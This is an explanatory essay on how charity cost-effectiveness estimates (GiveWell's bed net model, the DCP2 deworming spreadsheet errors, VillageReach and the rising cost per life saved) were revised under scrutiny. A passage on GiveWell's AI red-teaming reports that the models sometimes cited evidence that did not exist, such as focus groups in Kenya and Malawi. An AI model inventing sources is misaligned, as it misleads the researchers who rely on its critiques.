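# Downward revisions of charity cost-effectiveness estimates and what they imply for estimates of AI safety work

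## What a cost-per-outcome figure is and what counts as revising it

A cost-effectiveness estimate is an estimate of how much good a unit of money does, and can be expressed as a figure such as dollars per life saved. Charity evaluators, foundations and health ministries use these estimates to choose between programmes. In global health, several of the most influential estimates later fell by factors of two to a hundred when someone examined them closely, although they drew on randomised trials, household surveys and death statistics. Funders of work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same kind of choice, and some of them make the same kind of estimate, but without trials or surveys to draw on and rarely with an outcome to count. The revisions in global health therefore raise the question of how far anyone should trust estimates for AI safety work.

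Much of the record concerns two organisations. GiveWell is an American non-profit that researches charities, mostly in global health, and directs donors' money to the programmes it judges most cost-effective. It reported 131 grants worth $418 million in the year to January 2026 (GiveWell, 2026). The Disease Control Priorities project, a series of World Bank reviews, collects evidence on which health measures do the most good for their cost in poor countries. Its third edition covered 218 health interventions, according to *Country-Led Priority Setting for Health* (Alwan, Mirutse and colleagues), the first volume of the fourth edition. The second edition, published in 2006, contained a figure for deworming that was based on spreadsheet errors.

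### The units

Estimates for health programmes often count disability-adjusted life-years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* that DALYs equal the years of life lost to early death, plus the years lived with a condition multiplied by its disability weight, which measures severity from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). Dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition of weight 0.2 counts as two. Dividing a programme's cost by the DALYs it averts gives its cost in dollars per DALY averted.

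DALYs leave out income, which GiveWell wants to compare with health, so it converts every benefit into "units of value" using moral weights, which are judgements about how much one outcome matters relative to another. One unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. In December 2023 GiveWell assigned 116 units to averting the death of a child under five from malaria. It then divided a programme's units per dollar by those it credited to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. The result is a multiple of cash, so a programme at 10x does ten times as much good per dollar as the cash benchmark.

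All of these measures depend on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant, programme or person. *List of ways in which cost-effectiveness estimates can be misleading* (saulius, 2019) gives the example of a charity that hands out medicine people would otherwise have bought. Even if the medicine works very well, the charity has only saved those people money. A grant may also lead a government or another donor to put less money into the same programme ("funging") or more ("leverage"). Both terms come from GiveWell and appear in the *Guide to interpreting this cost-effectiveness analysis* that accompanies its bed net model.

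People easily confuse cost per item delivered with cost per outcome. In 2008, when the charity Nothing But Nets priced a net at $10, it told donors that $100 would save ten lives. Most children who sleep under a net would have survived without one, so the cost of saving a life has to include the nets that didn't save anyone. When saulius wrote, GiveWell's estimate for a similar charity was about $3,500 per life saved.

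### A worked example: bed nets in Uganda

At their simplest, GiveWell's models multiply the burden of a problem by a programme's effect on it, then divide by the cost to get the good done per dollar. GiveWell then makes a series of adjustments. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023) illustrates this with a simplified model of a campaign in Uganda by the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys insecticide-treated nets. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) gives a fuller version of the same model, including the intermediate steps. The numbers are three years old, so they show how the calculation works but are no guide to what a net campaign achieves today.

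Cost comes first. Delivering a net in Uganda cost $4.25. GiveWell estimated that people use 63% of the nets they receive, that 1.8 people sleep under each one, and that 17% of the population is under five, the age group at highest risk from malaria. Dividing $4.25 by those three numbers gives about $22 for each young child who sleeps under a net, so a grant of $1 million reaches some 45,000 of them. (The table in the uncertainty paper lists 65,838 children, which does not follow from $22 a child. The fuller version has 45,000.)

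Each net gives 2.0 years of effective protection, for a total of about 90,000 child-years. GiveWell estimated that without nets, malaria and the illnesses it worsens would kill 0.64% of young children a year, or roughly 575 over the period. Nets cut deaths by 51%, so the grant averts a little over 290, at about $3,400 each. At 116 units of value per death averted, the grant produces about 0.034 units per dollar, compared with roughly 0.003 for cash. The ratio is 10x using GiveWell's unrounded figures.

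GiveWell then added 15% to the benefit from saving young children to account for deaths averted among older children and adults, and 71% for higher incomes in later life. It raised the total by 38% for benefits and drawbacks it had not modelled in detail, and took off 4% for concerns about the charity itself and 33% for funging, which left a final estimate of 18x cash.

| Input | Best guess | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
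|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $22 | $18 | $30 |
| Years of effective coverage | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Yearly malaria mortality, under fives | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Reduction in malaria deaths | 51% | 45% | 58% |
| Added benefit: deaths averted at five and over | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| Added benefit: later income | 71% | 37% | 102% |
| Other benefits and drawbacks | +38% | +26% | +51% |
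| Charity-level factors | −4% | −10% | 0% |
| Funging | −33% | −58% | −14% |
| **Multiple of cash** | **18x** | **7x** | **27x** |

GiveWell's staff set the percentiles by judgement, because a trial's statistical margin of error doesn't cover doubts about the trial itself, and many inputs have no trial behind them. For the bottom row they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for every input from its range and calculates the result. Because the draws are rarely unfavourable for every input at once, the 7x is far less pessimistic than the roughly 2x that would come from combining all the 25th-percentile inputs, with the highest cost used instead of the lowest.

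GiveWell therefore put a one-in-four chance on the right answer being below 7x, well under half the headline figure of 18x. A later estimate of 9x would be half the original but still within GiveWell's original range, while a tenfold fall would be outside it. GiveWell acknowledges that the range reflects uncertainty about the values of the model's inputs but not about which inputs to include. If GiveWell had overlooked a large harm or benefit, both the 18x figure and the range would have been misleading. Even small choices change the result. The fuller version of the model, dated the same month, gives 15.5x, and the largest visible difference is a smaller allowance for later income.

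Nets are among the best-studied programmes in global health, but the trials mainly inform one row of the table, the reduction in malaria deaths. That estimate uses a review of 23 studies, in which nets cut malaria cases by 45%. The death rate comes from a statistical model of the global burden of disease. GiveWell then assumed that every death recorded as malaria comes with another 0.75 deaths recorded under some other cause. This assumption, which GiveWell calls a highly uncertain best guess, accounts for three in every seven deaths in the calculation. The income benefit is based on two studies of historical malaria eradication campaigns, whose combined result GiveWell discounted by 70%. The funging adjustment is a judgement about what other donors would have done.

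GiveWell also calculated how much each input alone could change the fuller version's 15.5x. Varying the effect of nets between its 25th and 75th percentiles shifts the result only from 14x to 17x. Varying the death rate shifts it from 8x to 21x, and varying the funging adjustment shifts it from 10x to 20x. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from inputs that the trials did not address. An estimate "backed by trials" is usually a product of several numbers, only one of which trials have measured well, and an error of a factor of two in the death rate changes the result by the same factor.

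### Four reasons a published figure changes

A downward revision is a later estimate that the same spending does less good than first stated. A published figure can also fall for other reasons. The possible causes are a corrected mistake, new evidence, a change in the world, or a change in the measure, and only the first two bear directly on whether the original estimate was reliable. One GiveWell changelog lists a corrected error in the effect of nets on malaria prevalence, a new cost per net for Uganda, and a new reference value for cash transfers. Anyone who compared the figures before and after would have seen a single change.

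Mistakes include omissions as well as wrong formulas and mistyped numbers. In its 2023 model, GiveWell assumed that between 5% and 10% of households would get nets from somewhere else if the campaigns stopped. It had not tried to measure this share and said the assumption might be too low. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025) lists among GiveWell's mistakes a failure to account for people who get help from other sources. ("Red teaming" is a deliberate search for faults in one's own work.) One could just as easily class this as new evidence, but either way the original model credited the campaigns with protection that some families would have had without them.

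New evidence can also raise an estimate. In 2024 GiveWell re-examined GiveDirectly's main programme, which gives households about $1,000 each, and concluded that it was three to four times as cost-effective as previously thought. GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* lists four main causes for the rise. The largest was spillovers, the gains to neighbours who received no cash but sold more to those who did. A study that distributed cash to 10,500 Kenyan households had found large spillovers, while four other studies of the same charity had found none or slight losses. GiveWell settled on spillovers worth 60% to 70% of the recipients' own gain. It also halved an unpublished finding that the transfers cut deaths of young children by 46%, which it considered surprisingly large. The programme's structure had not changed, so if GiveWell's reading of the new studies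 is right, the old figure was too low.

A cost-per-outcome figure can also change because prices move, diseases recede, or funders use up the cheapest opportunities, even if every earlier estimate was exact. For example, a charity that starts where a disease is most common will do less good with its next dollar than with its average dollar so far. GiveWell (2021) told donors that it generally expected the cost of saving a life to rise over time, so a higher figure in a later year could simply reflect that expected rise. Changes can also make a programme more cost-effective. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) discusses a programme of conditional cash transfers that proved about twice as cost-effective as forecast, in part because donors' dollars came to buy more locally. Such a case is little guide to the quality of the original evidence, but it is relevant to how well anyone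 can forecast a grant's results, since a donor pays for what happens after the estimate.

A cost-per-outcome figure can change because the measure of outcomes changed, even if the programme and the evidence about it stayed the same. When GiveWell adopted new moral weights in 2020, three of its recommended charities came out 4% to 13% more cost-effective relative to cash, because the new weights valued young children slightly more. The way DALYs are calculated has also changed. According to Turner and colleagues, a panel of public health experts set the disability weights for the original 1993 version, and a small group of health professionals set those for the 1996 revision. Since the 2010 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study, the weights have come from surveys of the general public. The study also no longer weights years of life by age or discounts future years. Two dollars-per-DALY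 figures published 15 years apart may therefore measure different things.

The re-evaluation of cash nearly caused a much larger shift of this kind. GiveWell's benchmark was its estimate for GiveDirectly, so tripling or quadrupling that estimate would have divided every other programme's multiple by three or four. A net campaign at 18x would have dropped to between 4.5x and 6x with no new information about nets. GiveWell kept the old benchmark at first, then in November 2025 redefined it as the value of extra consumption to a person living on $2.15 a day (GiveWell, 2026). The new benchmark leaves out spillovers and effects on mortality, and its value is about the same as before, at 0.003 units per dollar. Multiples from before and after the change therefore remain comparable, and GiveDirectly's programme is now rated at three to four times the benchmark.

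## Spreadsheet errors in the deworming estimate of a major report

In 2006 the second edition of the Disease Control Priorities report (DCP2) estimated that treating children for soil-transmitted worms (roundworm, whipworm and hookworm) cost $3.41 per DALY averted. It ranked only hygiene promotion as more cost-effective. By DCP2's figures, a dollar spent on deworming bought as much health as $34 spent on family planning or more than $90 on drug-resistant tuberculosis. Five years later GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet behind the deworming estimate and found five errors. Correcting all five raised the estimate to $326.43 per DALY averted.

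The original figure came from a prestigious source. The World Bank, the World Health Organization (WHO), the US National Institutes of Health and the Population Reference Bureau produced DCP2, mainly with a $3.5 million grant from the Gates Foundation, which gave another $4.4 million to spread the findings. The chapter on worms had 18 authors, many of them leading specialists. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (September 2011) lists some of the places that cited DCP2's deworming figures: an article in *The Lancet*, the most-cited paper in the journal *International Health*, a report by a consortium of aid organisations, and the work of several charity evaluators, including GiveWell. Another was Giving What We Can, which recommends charities to donors. According to its *Neglected Tropical Diseases* (2012), it launched in 2009 with an estimate of around $5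 per DALY for deworming, the best charitable option it could find.

### Getting hold of the calculation

DCP2 published its deworming estimate without showing the calculation. GiveWell wrote to Peter Hotez, the chapter's lead author, who sent some papers and referred the question to a colleague, who referred it to two more. After a long exchange, GiveWell still could not reconstruct the figure, so it asked a volunteer, Jonah Sinick, to build an estimate from the references these scholars had supplied. Although Sinick used the scholars' own inputs, his cost per DALY was much higher than DCP2's.

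The scholars then sent the spreadsheet, along with a table of infection rates used in it. The table had no clear labels, and the people involved in the calculation disagreed about what its numbers meant. Another scholar, who had worked on the table, supplied the unpublished paper it came from. Only then could GiveWell see that whoever built the spreadsheet had misread the table. The search had taken months and involved six scholars. Before publishing, GiveWell sent a draft to the scholars who had made the estimate, and they confirmed the major errors.

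### One symptom of one worm

The calculation started with a population of schoolchildren and an estimate of how many had each symptom of each worm. It then converted the benefit of treatment into DALYs, on the assumption that treatment would remove each symptom for exactly one year. GiveWell went through the spreadsheet and found that nearly all of the benefit came from cognitive impairment caused by roundworm.

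The figures for Latin America show the error. The table of infection rates listed 4,506 in every 100,000 children aged 5 to 14, or 45,060 per million, as *at risk* of cognitive impairment because of heavy infection. According to the unpublished paper, about 5% of such children are impaired, or 2,253 per million. The spreadsheet's creator counted all 45,060 as impaired, which is 20 times too many.

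The creator also applied the rate to the wrong population. The model started from a million people of all ages, of whom 208,530 were between 5 and 14. The figure of 45,060 cases was per million *children*, but the spreadsheet assigned all of those cases to these 208,530, which inflated the rate by another factor of 4.8. As a result, the spreadsheet implied that 22% of the region's schoolchildren had cognitive impairment from roundworm. The correct share was about 0.23%, lower by a factor of 96.

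The spreadsheet also overstated the severity of the condition. It used a disability weight of 0.463, about half as bad as death and not far below the 0.6 given to blindness. But the official description was of delayed development equivalent to losing 5 to 10 IQ points, and the same description had a weight of 0.024 under whipworm and hookworm. GiveWell suspected that someone had swapped two of the roundworm entries, cognitive impairment and intestinal blockage. Colin Mathers, an author of the Global Burden of Disease volume that listed the weights, confirmed this. His group had already noticed the swap and corrected it in WHO's own estimates, but the wrong weight had been in print since 1996. Here the spreadsheet's creator had correctly copied an official number that was 19 times too high.

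The other two errors concerned whipworm. The creator had swapped another pair of weights and had entered the duration of a symptom as 0.05 years instead of 12 months.

The uncorrected inputs for roundworm imply a burden far larger than the official one. About 110 million children aged 5 to 14 lived in Latin America. If 22% of them had a condition with a disability weight of 0.463, they would lose 22% × 110 million × 0.463 = 11.2 million DALYs a year. The official burden of roundworm from all symptoms was 31,000 DALYs a year in that group and 915,000 worldwide. The corrected inputs give about 6,000, which is consistent with the official figures. The official burden was public, in a volume that came out alongside DCP2, but only someone with the spreadsheet could have done this check because the 22% figure was not public.

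Taken together, the three roundworm errors overstated the benefit from this one symptom by a factor of about 1,850, yet the total was too high by a factor of only 96. The reason is that the overstatement of a total is an average of the overstatements of its parts, weighted by what each part contributes to the *correct* total, and cognitive impairment from roundworm contributes very little to that. GiveWell found that correcting the roundworm weights alone raised the cost per DALY sevenfold, which is possible only if this symptom had supplied at least 90% of the original benefit. Applying the Latin American factors everywhere, its share after all the corrections is about 5%, and 5% of 1,850 is roughly 93. The remaining symptoms add little, because the errors had inflated most of them far less, and had shrunk some. Intestinal blockage, for example, had been given the 0.024 that belonged to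 cognitive impairment. (The two prevalence errors also multiply to 96, but that is a coincidence.)

### From $3.41 to $326, and part of the way back

GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates*, from November 2011, sets out the figures it reached at different stages of the work.

| Cost per DALY | What the calculation included |
|---|---|
| $3.41 | DCP2's original inputs |
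| $23.92 | Corrected roundworm weights only |
| $256 | Corrected prevalence and whipworm weights, but the old roundworm weights |
| $529 | Corrected prevalence and both sets of weights |
| $385 | The same, with long-term effects added incorrectly |
| $326 | All five corrections, without long-term effects |
| $138 | All five corrections, with long-term effects |
| $82.54 | Sinick's independent estimate, with cheaper treatment |

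Not all the errors had made deworming look more cost-effective. Correcting the prevalence and the roundworm weights raised the cost to $515, and correcting the two whipworm errors lowered it to $326. When GiveWell first wrote to the spreadsheet's author, it had found only four of the five errors and had itself mishandled the long-term effects.

DCP2's method gives $326 when carried out correctly, but it understates the benefits of deworming because it counts only one year of them, even for a child whose death the treatment prevented. Counting lifelong impairment and the remaining years of life lowers the cost to $138. That figure is an equal-weighted average across regions, which range from $77 in East Asia and the Pacific to $412 in the Middle East and North Africa. Most of the further drop to Sinick's $82.54 comes from using a cost per child treated of 8.5 cents instead of DCP2's 22.5 cents.

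GiveWell's best guess for deworming was $30 to $80 per DALY, or roughly 9 to 23 times the published $3.41. This range is a better measure of how far DCP2 misled its readers than the factor of 96, which compares a wrong calculation with a corrected one that GiveWell didn't believe either. The correction still mattered for decisions, because it made deworming look worse than vaccines and bed nets, at $138 or $326, when it had looked far better than both at $3.41. GiveWell still considered deworming highly promising, and its later recommendation rested mainly on evidence that treated children earn more as adults.

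DCP2 also misprints the cost of treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms that people pick up from fresh water. Page 46 gives the cost as $336 to $692 per DALY, but a misplaced decimal point on page 476 makes it $3.36 to $6.92. GiveWell had learned of the misprint about a year before it found the spreadsheet errors. Giving What We Can had used both low figures, one from the misprint and the other from a misread table, and thought them in line with its other evidence. The two were nearly the same by chance, which made each look more believable. By October 2012 Giving What We Can was citing about $170 per DALY, which it had converted from a GiveWell estimate of around $5,000 per life saved. It expected the true cost to be lower because deworming charities eventually hand their programmes over to governments. It thought this might multiply the benefit by as much as five,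 but had no data to estimate the multiplier.

### Whether the rest of the table was as bad

Deworming was the only DCP2 estimate that GiveWell examined in depth. GiveWell chose it partly because of its ranking and partly because $3.41 did not fit what GiveWell knew about the costs and effects of treatment, and a separate study had put the cost at $280. GiveWell was also considering whether to recommend a deworming charity. A figure that someone investigates because it looks too good is more likely than most to be wrong.

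GiveWell still had reason to suspect DCP2's other figures. The mistakes had little to do with worms in particular, and a worm specialist checking the spreadsheet would have caught them, so GiveWell inferred that no specialist had checked it. As far as it could tell, the people who made this estimate had also written DCP2's chapter on cost-effectiveness and worked on many of the others.

In the comments under GiveWell's post, a reader, Nick Beckstead, gave a 30% chance that another highly rated DCP2 figure was off by a factor of ten or more because of simple computational errors, and a 10% chance that it was off by a factor of 100. Before GiveWell's discovery, Beckstead might have said 10% and 3%, but would have gone on using DCP2 even at the higher odds. GiveWell replied that about 31% of all DCP2 estimates were more than a factor of ten from the average, and fewer than 3% were more than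 a factor of 100 from it. Errors as common as Beckstead allowed for could therefore explain the entire spread between the best and worst programmes, in which case the ranking would carry no information. This probably overstates the problem, since GiveWell applied Beckstead's odds to the whole table, when they were for highly rated programmes, where errors that make a programme look better are more common. Still, the comparison shows how accurate the estimates must be for their ranking to be informative.

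Errors that make a programme look bad are much harder to discover. If a mistake had multiplied the cost of an excellent vaccine by 100, the vaccine would have dropped towards the bottom of the table, no charity would have quoted the figure, and nobody would have spent months writing to its authors. DCP2's schistosomiasis estimate was nearly missed in this way. Even the correctly printed $336 to $692 was probably about ten times too pessimistic. Sinick arrived at $28 to $70, mostly by replacing DCP2's disability weight of about 0.005 with the 0.02 to 0.05 that researchers had by then come to accept. GiveWell found this out only because it was already investigating deworming. The known errors in DCP2 are therefore a poor guide to whether its figures were too optimistic on average, though they are more useful for showing what happens to a donor who funds whatever is at the top.

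Will Crouch, another commenter, worried that the correction might have a similar bias, because someone who looks only for overstatements will find only those, and the corrected figure may end up too low. GiveWell answered that it had not set out to debunk deworming and pointed to the errors it had found in the other direction.

Nobody noticed the mistake for five years. GiveWell suggested that a cost per DALY is hard to compare with anything a doctor or aid worker knows from experience, and that worm specialists rarely have the time or the familiarity with DALY spreadsheets to check the calculations. In most fields a badly wrong number eventually produces strange results, but an aid donor can use one indefinitely because the children get their pills either way and nobody measures how many DALYs the pills avert.

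GiveWell concluded that it should put little weight on estimates it could not check, and perhaps invest less in making them. Carl Shulman, commenting on that second post, argued instead for spending more on independent critics, starting with the top-rated programmes and working down. He pointed out that the $3.5 million behind DCP2 was tiny beside the billions spent on aid, and thought a similar sum spent on critics would probably improve the data a great deal. GiveWell agreed that this would remove most errors of the deworming kind, but still objected that a simple estimate ignores local differences, while a detailed one becomes too complicated for outside experts to check. Shulman's proposal seems right as far as errors are concerned, since a small organisation found these five in a few months and spent most of that time obtaining documents.

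### How common such errors are

Spreadsheet errors are common. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) collects 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone, and on average made a mistake in 3.9% of cells. If each of a spreadsheet's *n* distinct formulas has an independent probability *p* of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 100 formulas, that chance is 63% even with an error rate of 1%, and 98% with a rate of 3.9%. Professional auditors and other inspectors who spent days on each of 85 working spreadsheets found errors in 94% of them.

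These percentages need some care because the spreadsheets people choose to audit may not be typical, and researchers disagree about what counts as a significant error, as Pryor (2008) points out in *Correctness is not enough*. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008) reports an audit of 25 spreadsheets from five organisations that measured how much correcting each error changed the results. Many corrections changed the results little or not at all, and devastating errors were rare. The sample is small, and the paper offers its conclusions only as hypotheses.

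A model of HIV treatment built for policymakers in Haiti is a closer parallel to DCP2. In *Implementing parallel spreadsheet models for health policy decisions*, Bailey, Bono and colleagues (2018) describe having one programmer make the same revisions to three versions of the spreadsheet, which differed only in how their formulas were written. After the standard checks, they compared the outputs, since any disagreement meant a mistake in at least one version. They found 58 original mistakes, in about 3% of the cells the programmer had changed, and these spread through the formulas until 22% of all cells were off by more than 5%. A few cells were too high by a factor of more than eight. For the outcomes policymakers would look at, such as the number of people on treatment, the figures in the worst version were 26% to 76% too high, while those in the best version were correct.

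Errors of that size are common enough to expect in any large model, but they are far smaller than a factor of 96. Most of the deworming error came from an input that someone misunderstood and two numbers that someone else had swapped in an official table years earlier, not from ordinary formula mistakes. Three parallel versions of the DCP2 spreadsheet would have agreed with one another if the same person had misread the same table for all three. A comparison with a number from outside the model exposed the error.

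Published health-economic models contain large errors too. Thom (2022), in *Correction to: Deterministic and Probabilistic Analysis of a Simple Markov Model*, withdrew most of a headline result about how often two methods of analysis favour different treatments. In one comparison, the rate of disagreement fell from 54.9% to 1.6%. A reader at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche had noticed that the code for one analysis added the cost of treatment in every cycle instead of only the first. *Errors in Simulation Model* (2024) corrects, nearly three years after publication, a cost-effectiveness model of Alzheimer's drugs that had a plus sign in place of a minus. These cases don't show how common such errors are. *Reproducibility of published model-based cancer drug cost-effectiveness analyses* sets out a plan to measure how many analyses of that kind others can reproduce.

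In the nine experiments that Panko reviews, with more than 1,000 participants in total, people inspecting a spreadsheet found 60% of its errors on average. GiveWell's own review of the deworming spreadsheet also left errors behind. Over a year after GiveWell published its corrected version, a supporter, David Barry, worked through it. *Guest post from David Barry about deworming cost-effectiveness* reports another error left over from DCP2, as well as a faulty formula in a sheet that GiveWell had built itself. Fixing the formula changed the final estimates by about 10%.

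### Recent error-finding at GiveWell

GiveWell now looks for errors in its own work more systematically. In 2023 its staff checked the models for its four top charities and reported four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. Such a check can turn up reasons to spend more on a programme as well as less. GiveWell thought the findings could lead it to make $5 million to $40 million of grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and to cut other grants by a similar amount, out of about $325 million.

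In July 2025 GiveWell made a mistake of that kind in public. Its *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* compared the results of two past grants with the forecasts, including one to New Incentives, a charity that pays Nigerian caregivers small sums to have their children vaccinated. Twelve days after publication, GiveWell discovered an error in its calculation of the cost per death averted. It had estimated that $120 million of grants averted about 27,000 deaths, and the corrected figure was about 45,000. GiveWell also decided that using the $120 million was misleading, because the charity had not yet spent all of it, and rewrote the comparison around the first $17 million. The charity had done better than forecast even before the correction, so the error understated its success. If the estimate had appeared in a ranked table like DCP2's, nobody might have looked for the error.

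Between May and September 2025, GiveWell also tested whether AI models could criticise its research. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes the procedure. Staff gave a model GiveWell's documents and a summary of the academic literature, and told it to generate 20 to 30 possible criticisms, discard those the documents already covered, and keep the best 15. Researchers then read the output. The process took about 75 minutes of staff time for each of six programme areas.

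About 15% of the criticisms were useful. One was that GiveWell's model of malnutrition treatment compared children's weight at admission, when they are sickest, with their weight at discharge. Some of the children would have gained weight anyway, and GiveWell agreed that this probably inflated its estimate. Most of the other criticisms were irrelevant or rested on misunderstandings, and some cited evidence that did not exist, such as focus groups in Kenya and Malawi. The AI models also had difficulty using GiveWell's spreadsheets, so their estimates of how much a flaw would change the result were unreliable.

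These results are for models more than a year old. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that the useful share had risen to about 30%. Todd argued in *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem* that the design of the process had held the models back. Todd also built an alternative that divided the work between several AI agents and cost about $30 for the first programme. GiveWell replied that it had since built its own multi-agent system, which performed better than the original process.

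By August 2026, GiveWell had trained an AI model that could, with human oversight, catch errors in its cost-effectiveness spreadsheets that staff had previously found by tedious review. Its attempts to have AI criticise the underlying research had been less successful. A tool like this might well have spotted that the same description of cognitive impairment had a weight of 0.463 for one worm and 0.024 for the other two, but it would have needed the unpublished paper to find out that the 45,060 children were only at risk.

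## How the published cost of saving a life rose under scrutiny

In 2009 GiveWell estimated that its top-rated charity saved a life for about $545. Its latest published figure for bed nets is $5,500. Part of this tenfold rise came from switching to a charity with a different programme, and much of the rest came from factors that the early calculations had left out. No single mistake like those in the deworming spreadsheet explains the rise.

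### A vaccine project in Mozambique

The $545 estimate was for VillageReach, a charity founded in Seattle that helps African health systems supply rural clinics. From 2002 to 2007 it ran a pilot project in Cabo Delgado, a province of Mozambique. Clinic workers had been travelling to warehouses to collect vaccines that were not always in stock, and VillageReach delivered the vaccines by truck instead.

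VillageReach estimated that vaccinating a child this way cost $5.76, including the government's share. GiveWell converted this into a cost per life using DCP2, which put the cost of fully vaccinating a child in sub-Saharan Africa at $14.21 and the cost of averting a death at about $200. VillageReach's much lower cost per child implied a cost per life well under $200, or about $80 in strict proportion. The "under $200" figure that people later attributed to VillageReach combined the charity's own costs with a ratio from DCP2, the report that contained the deworming errors.

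To get a more conservative estimate, GiveWell charged all of VillageReach's expenses to the pilot, assumed that the benefits stopped in 2008, and credited the charity only with the gap in vaccination rates between Cabo Delgado and Niassa, a nearby province where VillageReach had not worked. The result was $41 per extra child vaccinated, or $545 per life saved using DCP2's ratio. GiveWell was cautious about costs and the duration of benefits, but it still credited VillageReach with the whole gap between the two provinces.

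That credit came into question in 2012, when GiveWell's *Rethinking VillageReach's pilot project* reported that vaccination had risen by more similar amounts in the two provinces than GiveWell had first thought. To check for other explanations, GiveWell had originally asked VillageReach about other charities in the area and looked at national vaccination rates across Africa. It had not looked into money from foreign governments, which had started paying into common funds for Mozambique's health ministry around 2000. Staff at USAID, the American aid agency, recalled that Cabo Delgado and Niassa had spent an unusually large share of these funds on vaccination. By September, GiveWell's understanding was that the provinces could have done this, but USAID didn't know whether they had.

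If the deliveries had caused the rise, vaccination should have fallen after they stopped in 2007. VillageReach's own survey found 89% of young children fully vaccinated in 2010, about the same as in 2008, but a national survey in 2011 found a substantial drop in Cabo Delgado while nearby provinces improved. VillageReach pointed out that the province had meanwhile gained 20 health centres, which could have kept rates up.

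GiveWell concluded that VillageReach might well have caused the increase, but was no longer confident of this. It now thought that its newer top charities, which provided bed nets and deworming, had been better choices even when it was recommending VillageReach. It did not calculate a new cost per life for the pilot.

The expansion that donors had funded, with over $2 million given on GiveWell's recommendation, was also going badly. In March 2012 GiveWell reported that the projected costs had roughly doubled and that VillageReach had cut its plans from eight provinces to four. In two provinces, deliveries had stopped for several months of 2011 because money expected from other funders to pay health workers had not arrived.

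### Bed nets, from $100 to $5,500

In November 2011 GiveWell ranked the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) above VillageReach, estimating AMF's cost at about $1,600 per life saved. GiveWell's *Update on Against Malaria Foundation's costs* (2012) gives a figure of $1,600 if an additional net cost $5.15, or $1,700 if AMF's overheads brought that to $5.54. GiveWell had found 15 cents per net in costs it had missed, but the total cost per net still fell from its previous estimate of $6.31, mainly because AMF was distributing many more nets.

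At the time, AMF's website put the cost of saving a life at $100. Rob Mather, who runs AMF, explained in the comments under GiveWell's update that this meant 20 nets at $5 each. The economist Jeffrey Sachs had also arrived at 20 nets per life, or $200 at $10 a net, by assuming that every hundred nets save one child a year for five years. The philosopher Peter Singer, quoted in GiveWell (2017), objects that Sachs's calculation applies to nets in use, and some distributed nets are never used. Mather accepted that 20 nets might be too few, because campaigns now covered whole communities instead of mainly young children, and gave a new range of 20 to 100 nets, or $100 to $500 per life.

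Mather also argued that GiveWell was too pessimistic because it assumed nets lasted 2.2 years, when he expected more than three, and ignored malaria deaths among people over five. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, replied that GiveWell knew of no rigorous studies of whether nets prevented those deaths. Even if nets lasted twice as long as GiveWell assumed, and Mather was right about older victims and the price of a net, the cost would still be about $530 per life, above the top of AMF's range. But Mather's point about older people had merit, and by 2023 GiveWell was adding 15% to the benefit of nets in Uganda to account for deaths averted at five and over.

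GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life rose to $2,300 by the end of 2012, after Jonah Sinick, who had built the independent deworming estimate, found a problem with its page on nets. A year later it was $3,400, or $3,200 without overheads. According to David Barry's *Notes on GiveWell's recommended charities* (2013), the price of a net had risen to $6.13, and GiveWell had cut its estimate of nets' effect by 20% because mosquitoes were becoming resistant to the insecticide. The 20% was a subjective guess. Barry thought it slightly too pessimistic, so he used $3,000 per life.

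The figure then barely changed for several years. *Long-lasting insecticide treated nets* (2015) cites $3,340, and saulius gave about $3,500 in 2019. From November 2020, GiveWell gave a range of $3,000 to $5,000 for its top charities, according to a reply to a_mai (2020) in *On GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life*. GiveWell later calculated an average of $4,500 for the grants it directed to AMF in 2020.

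GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, lists the latest figures. The average costs per life saved, over grants from 2022 to 2024, are $5,500 for nets, $4,500 for cash incentives for vaccination, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine and $3,500 for vitamin A supplements.

| Date | Cost per life | What the figure describes | What changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
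| 2009 | Under $200 | VillageReach's cost per child in Mozambique, with DCP2's ratio (GiveWell) | – |
| 2009 | $545 | The same pilot, donors' costs only (GiveWell) | Method |
| 2012 | $100, then $100–$500 | AMF's own figures for nets (GiveWell) | Programme and estimator |
| 2011–12 | $1,600 | AMF, cost of additional nets (GiveWell) | Estimator and method |
| End of 2012 | $2,300 | AMF, cost of additional nets (Sinick) | Method: a problem corrected |
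| 2013 | $3,400 | AMF, with overheads (Barry) | Method (resistance, overheads) and price |
| Late 2020 | $3,000–$5,000 | Several charities (a_mai) | Programmes |
| 2020 grants | $4,500 | AMF, average of grants (GiveWell) | Programme, countries and method |
| 2022–24 grants | $5,500 | AMF, three-year average, rounded up (GiveWell) | Countries, price and method |

Only GiveWell's figures for AMF come close to forming a series, and the countries they cover have changed over time. The choice of country can affect an estimate more than ten years of revisions. Among the grants GiveWell made in 2024, vitamin A supplements cost $953 per life saved in Niger and $17,271 in Côte d'Ivoire.

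### Many small losses

In 2013 Sinick, who had also worked as a research analyst at GiveWell, drew the general lesson from this history that opportunities in every field he knew of tended to look worse the more he learned about them. He had expected a closer look at a charity to reveal good news about as often as bad. He thought AMF had held up unusually well.

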